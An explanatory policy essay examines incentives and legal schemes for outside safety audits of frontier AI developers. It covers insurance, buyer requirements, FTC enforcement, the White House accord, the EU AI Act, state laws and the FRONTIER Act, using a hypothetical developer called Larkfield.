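Insurers could offer certified companies lower premiums or wider cover, but for now many are preparing to reduce cover for everyone. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and that regulators have approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI.

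An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask for a certificate. But insurers that are allowed to exclude AI do not have to, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Many existing policies also still cover AI because they do not mention it.

A few specialist insurers base their terms on checks of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures only companies that meet AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. One customer is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The German insurer Munich Re evaluates a system itself, agrees on a target such as an error rate, and pays if the system misses it. Neither insurer sells these policies to a company that refuses testing.

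These insurance policies are small. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through a subsidiary instead.

Insurers may also ask too little of their customers. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. CSIS concludes that AI insurers need licensed verifiers to tell them what their customers are doing. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, funded the CSIS paper, but the cyber insurance study supports the narrower claim that insurers do not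 automatically inspect their customers strictly.

The insurers of Larkfield's customers might have more influence over Larkfield than its own insurers do. For most kinds of harm, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that buys a model under such a limit bears most of the remaining risk, so its insurer could offer better terms if the bank used only certified models.

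### Buyers that refuse uncertified suppliers

Buyers can shut a supplier out of a market if enough of them impose the same requirement. CSIS gives an example from shipping, where nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and European governments cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. The ships could no longer unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

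The measure worked because the ports' demands were nearly universal and shipowners could not easily get the insurance elsewhere. A single bank that insists on a safety certificate has much less power. According to CSIS, large companies often accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier developers. If none of these developers had a certificate, the bank would have to drop its demand or do without the best models.

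Governments are larger customers, and they can set requirements in their purchasing rules. The April bill in Connecticut would have stopped state agencies from buying AI whose use did not meet state standards. It would also have required agencies to publish an impact assessment at least 60 days before using what they bought. The bill made the buyer responsible for the assessment, but a state could go further and ask the developer for an independent certificate.

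There is little evidence yet that certificates change which AI models customers buy. Ball expects companies in regulated industries to value a quasi-official certificate, and thinks its effect on a developer's reputation may matter more than an ordinary fine. In the food industry, suppliers will get certified when supermarkets demand it, but a supermarket may file the certificate without reading the audit. Researchers could learn more by comparing which developers win government contracts before and after an agency starts to require certificates.

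### When a safety claim is false

American law already penalizes some false claims about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. If Larkfield advertises that outside experts test every model before release, but they test only half, the FTC could bring a case without proving that a model hurt anyone.

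In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company misled anyone. Investigations are expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong, and Anthropic has said this one could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

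The final penalty may be smaller than the cost of the investigation. When the FTC first catches a company in a deception, it often obtains an order to stop, and the company faces fines only if it breaks that order. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 promised yearly re-checks. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. That sum would not deter a frontier developer that could save millions by cutting its tests, although bad publicity might.

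Deception law can also lead developers to make vaguer claims. The FTC could check a claim that Larkfield ran 1,000 tests on version 7, but would struggle to disprove that Larkfield "takes safety seriously". A cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish only the second statement. A certificate counteracts this if it requires specific, dated claims and customers accept nothing less.

Investors can also sue over important false statements in the documents for a public share sale, so a developer that describes its safety work there may have far more to lose than it would from a first FTC case.

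### Is a certificate worth a six-week delay?

The rewards must cover the cost of the audit and any delay it causes. Public evidence does not show how much a frontier developer gains by releasing first. Suppose a new model would bring Larkfield $100 million a week in extra profit, and certification would delay its release by six weeks, about as long as Anthropic postponed its pretraining in 2026. The delay would cost Larkfield $600 million, even if no customers left for a rival.

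| Reward | Assumption | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper insurance | The premium on $300 million of cover falls from 5% to 2.5% | $7.5 million |
| Full legal shield | It removes a 5% chance of a $1.5 billion judgment | $75 million |
| Access to customers | Buyers that insist on a certificate provide 20% of the profit | $1.04 billion |

The insurance cover matches OpenAI's reported limit. The judgment is as large as Anthropic's copyright settlement, although Ball's liability shield would not have applied to that case. The other figures are invented.

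In this example, insurance and legal protection together are worth less than one week of delay would cost, so whether certification is profitable depends on access to customers. Larkfield would roughly break even if buyers that provided a tenth of its profit insisted on a certificate. Keeping those buyers would be worth $520 million, and the other two rewards would add $82.5 million. With fewer such buyers, Larkfield would do better to release the model uncertified.

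Larkfield could reduce the delay by letting auditors examine its security and management while the model was still in training. Even the two smaller rewards might then be enough to pay for the audit. But the auditors would have less time with the finished model, so their certificate would provide less evidence about it.

None of these rewards grows in proportion to the harm a catastrophe would do to strangers. An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, and a customer mainly wants a product that works. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the non-profit Fathom, recommends voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and property damage, encouraged by market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. For catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, Fathom thinks the stakes are too high to let developers opt out.

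## Voluntary and compulsory AI audits in 2026

No American law yet in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028, Congress has a stricter bill in committee, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The European Union already expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models. These schemes differ in which companies they cover, what the auditors or evaluators check, and what happens to a company that fails or does not take part.

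### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Later White House statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and contains four commitments:

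1. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If Larkfield had designed a weak misuse filter and it worked as designed, the auditor could pass it.

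Larkfield could also choose almost anyone as its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the omission still matters. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them.

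The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's wording is also too loose for the Federal Trade Commission to easily bring a deception case.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft.

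The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
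| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives no date by which the auditors must finish. Larkfield could sign a contract on December 31, meet the deadline and still have no findings a year later. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before their deadline for having the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan's model suggests that it could make the work safer without slowing the race.

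### Outside evaluators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

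The act does not make developers hire an outside auditor. More specific rules are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Under the code, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as the developer. A developer can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched in good time for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may be able to use this exception often.

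The developer picks the evaluator and sends the full results to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary. The evaluators test a model and do not audit the whole company.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to examine a model, and it can order the developer to withdraw the model from the market. A company that has not signed the code still has to comply with the act in some other way.

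Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out of the White House accord, both signed the European code. Meta, whose chief executive reportedly drafted the accord, refused to sign the code in 2025. Staying out of one agreement is therefore weak evidence that a company objects to outside checks in general. The company may object to particular terms, or to being bound by them.

### Three state laws and one audit requirement

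California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a template that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but does not require them to hire any.

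New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Each will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

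Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from making companies document their safety work to making them demonstrate it. But the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. If Larkfield promises ten tests and runs nine, its auditor will report a breach, while a rival that promises five and runs all five will pass. Both frameworks are public, so a customer could see that Larkfield did more, but only by reading the frameworks as well as the audit results.

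### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The strictest American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026. Its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

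| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or has begun to | Publish a risk report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have a compliance audit every year |
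| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have an IVO assess their safety continuously |

**The compliance audit** resembles the one in Illinois. The developer picks the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has followed its own framework, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, Larkfield could not pass by promising very little.

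An IVO assesses whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. The government licenses IVOs, and the developer picks one.

Suppose Larkfield's model would bring benefits worth $30 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the outcome would depend on the IVO's judgment. It would also depend on forecasts of the benefits, which Larkfield has an incentive to exaggerate. The test also allows a model to pass even if the people at risk get few of the benefits.

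The procedure is better than the standard. An IVO must report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't see it first and press for changes. If new information overturns a favorable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check the first. An IVO must also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

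However, the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries that an IVO causes through willful misconduct. Without this protection, few organizations could afford to assess a company whose failure might cost billions, but the protection also means that a lenient IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence and reputation.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so an IVO that is reluctant to reach it can delay the referral. The secretary can then issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final one lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

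The bill has much less force against risks that are serious but not imminent. Developers can be fined for refusing to hire an IVO, blocking its access or misleading the government about their response. The bill sets no fine for getting a bad assessment or rejecting the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory. Larkfield's customers would see the redacted report, and their reaction could be the main penalty.

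### The bill's prospects and its effect on state law

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. Londono (2026) cautions in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that an administration that prefers light regulation could veto any bill.

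The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would block. This could leave a period without required audits, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to arrange their first federal audit. If the bill became law in January 2028, it would block Illinois's audits just as they were due to begin, and federal audits might not start until January 2029. The IVO assessments could take longer still, because the government would first have to write rules and license an IVO.

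States could still set conditions on the AI they buy. An alternative, which Parekh's newsletter calls "a federal floor, not a ceiling", would keep the national minimum and let states set stricter rules.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Whom it covers | What outsiders check | Who picks them | What the public sees | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether controls work as intended | The developer | Nothing required | None |
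| EU act and code | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | The model's systemic risks | The developer, though the Commission can send its own experts | Summaries at most | 3% of revenue, or €15 million if higher |
| California and New York | Large developers | No outside check required | Nobody | Safety frameworks | Fines, but none for lacking an audit |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the developer's framework | The developer | At least the framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
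| FRONTIER Act audit | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | The developer | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Very large developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

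Every scheme that uses auditors lets the developer choose its own. The FRONTIER Act's licences and re-checks limit the damage this can do, but no American scheme assigns auditors at random, an approach that worked in Gujarat.

### Whether $1 million a day would deter anyone

A fine deters a shortcut if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds what the company saves. The FRONTIER Act's main fine grows by up to $1 million a day for each violation, but the savings may grow daily too. Suppose Larkfield drops a safeguard that its framework promises, and this saves it *s* dollars a day. If it does so for *n* days and has a probability *p* of getting caught, the fine deters it only if

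*p* × *n* × $1 million > *n* × *s*,

which simplifies to *p* × $1 million > *s*.

Regardless of the number of days, the maximum fine deters only shortcuts that save less than $500,000 a day if the chance of detection is 50%, or less than $100,000 if it is 10%.

In the earlier example, a new model brought Larkfield $100 million a week in extra profit. Larkfield would therefore gain $600 million by skipping tests that its framework required and releasing the model six weeks early. The fine for one violation lasting 42 days would be at most $42 million, so the early release would be profitable even if Larkfield were certain to be caught. A court would have to count at least 15 separate violations to make it unprofitable.

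The same fine could destroy a smaller company. The smallest company in the "large" tier has revenue of $50 million over three years, or about $46,000 a day, and the maximum daily fine is about 22 times that. At the bottom of the "very large" tier, revenue is about $4.6 million a day, and the maximum fine is about 22% of it. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, would lose less than 1%.

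A fine based on revenue avoids this problem. The next table covers a case in which this $50 billion developer breaks a rule for a year with a 10% chance of detection, and a court counts one violation and imposes the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest saving it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | $365 million | $36.5 million |
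| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

Courts often impose less than the maximum, so the real figures would probably be lower. But a court could also order Larkfield to comply, and the publicity might drive away customers.

Even the $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order is less than the $14 million a day that Larkfield's model earns. But anyone who willfully defies such an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine, so the threat of prison may deter them more.

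### Developers beyond the auditors' reach

The audit requirements deliberately exempt small developers, since an audit could cost them a large share of their income. But the FRONTIER Act would also exempt some companies that are not small, because it would require audits only of developers that exceed thresholds for both spending and revenue. A start-up that raised $5 billion, trained a very powerful model and used it only for its own research could have no revenue and so need no audit, though it would still have to report critical incidents. The Illinois law also has a revenue threshold.

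The computing threshold could also become outdated, because developers will need fewer operations to build an equally dangerous model as training methods improve. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so Congress would have to lower it if dangerous models fell below it. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover such models for longer.

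The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act both cover foreign developers that do business in the relevant market, but enforcing them abroad can be difficult. If a Chinese developer had no staff or property in the United States, an American court could fine it but would struggle to collect, and the developer's auditors would need access to offices and records in China. The White House accord has only American signatories.

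Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outsiders can test it without asking the developer, which makes this part of an audit easier. They still can't see the developer's training records or unreleased models. If they find a danger, an emergency order could stop the developer's work but would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a copy and was acting alone. A check before release is therefore much more useful for these models than one afterwards.

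These gaps matter for the race as well as for safety. Parekh describes a long-running disagreement between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about China and open-source AI. If American developers had to slow down while foreign ones did not, the foreign companies would gain ground. This objection is weaker against an audit that causes little delay than against a limit on speed.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

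In November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law that would go further than the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model much stronger than its predecessors to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this rule.

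David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

Some critics who want more regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

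Audits can favor large companies because much of their cost does not depend on the company's size. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but about 30% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier. But that smallest company also spends at least $333 million a year on AI development, so the audit would add at most 1.5% to its costs. Companies below the tier would not need an audit. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and does not treat every developer alike.

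The tiers address the concern that audits would crush start-ups, but Anthropic could still benefit from a rule that binds its large rivals. Suppose Larkfield builds a much stronger model 90 days before its rival does, and each then has to wait 75 days before using it in research. Larkfield's lead is still 90 days. The rule has kept Larkfield from extending that lead, but hasn't helped the rival catch up. If the rival is abroad and ignores the rule, the lead shrinks to 15 days. A company that only wanted to protect its position would therefore have mixed feelings about such a rule.

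The companies' lobbying is hard to interpret too. The NYU center reports that the technology lobby fought the Illinois law without Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies may have stayed out because they believed in audits, because they expected to cope with audits better than their competitors would, or for both reasons.

Companies can also capture a scheme by keeping it weak. New York dropped its audit requirement under pressure from industry, and the White House accord, which the head of a signatory reportedly drafted, has no penalties. Sacks's charge is therefore a reason to look at who writes the thresholds and chooses the auditors, not a reason to prefer voluntary promises to law. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, which would at least make any lack of independence harder to hide.

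### Delay and false comfort

Londono argues for light rules that deal with the main dangers without sacrificing innovation. The FRONTIER Act's regular checks would probably cause little delay, because a developer can release a model without waiting for its auditor or its IVO, as long as it publishes its own risk report by the day of release. For the same reason, the checks would seldom stop a premature release. In Choi and colleagues' model, even perfect tests fail to prevent one if nobody has to wait for the results.

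Amodei's plan would cause more delay, though it might not affect customers at first. Larkfield could presumably still sell the new model during the wait, since the rule concerns its use in building the next one. Customers would be affected later, when that next model arrived two or three months late. The delay would be worthwhile if evaluators found and fixed a serious fault. If they had too few staff to finish their tests, Larkfield would lose the time and the public would gain little.

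Customers may also mistake a narrow audit for an endorsement of the whole system, as Desai warns. The risk is greatest under the accord, because by January all six companies may be able to say truthfully that they have an external auditor, whatever that auditor has agreed to examine. Legislators might also decide that the problem no longer needs a law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

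The companies could reduce this danger without waiting for Congress. When they announce their auditors, they could publish the scope of each contract, including which models and records the auditor may not see, and the date the first report is due. This would cost a company little if it had hired a serious auditor, but would embarrass one that had hired a lenient auditor for a narrow task.
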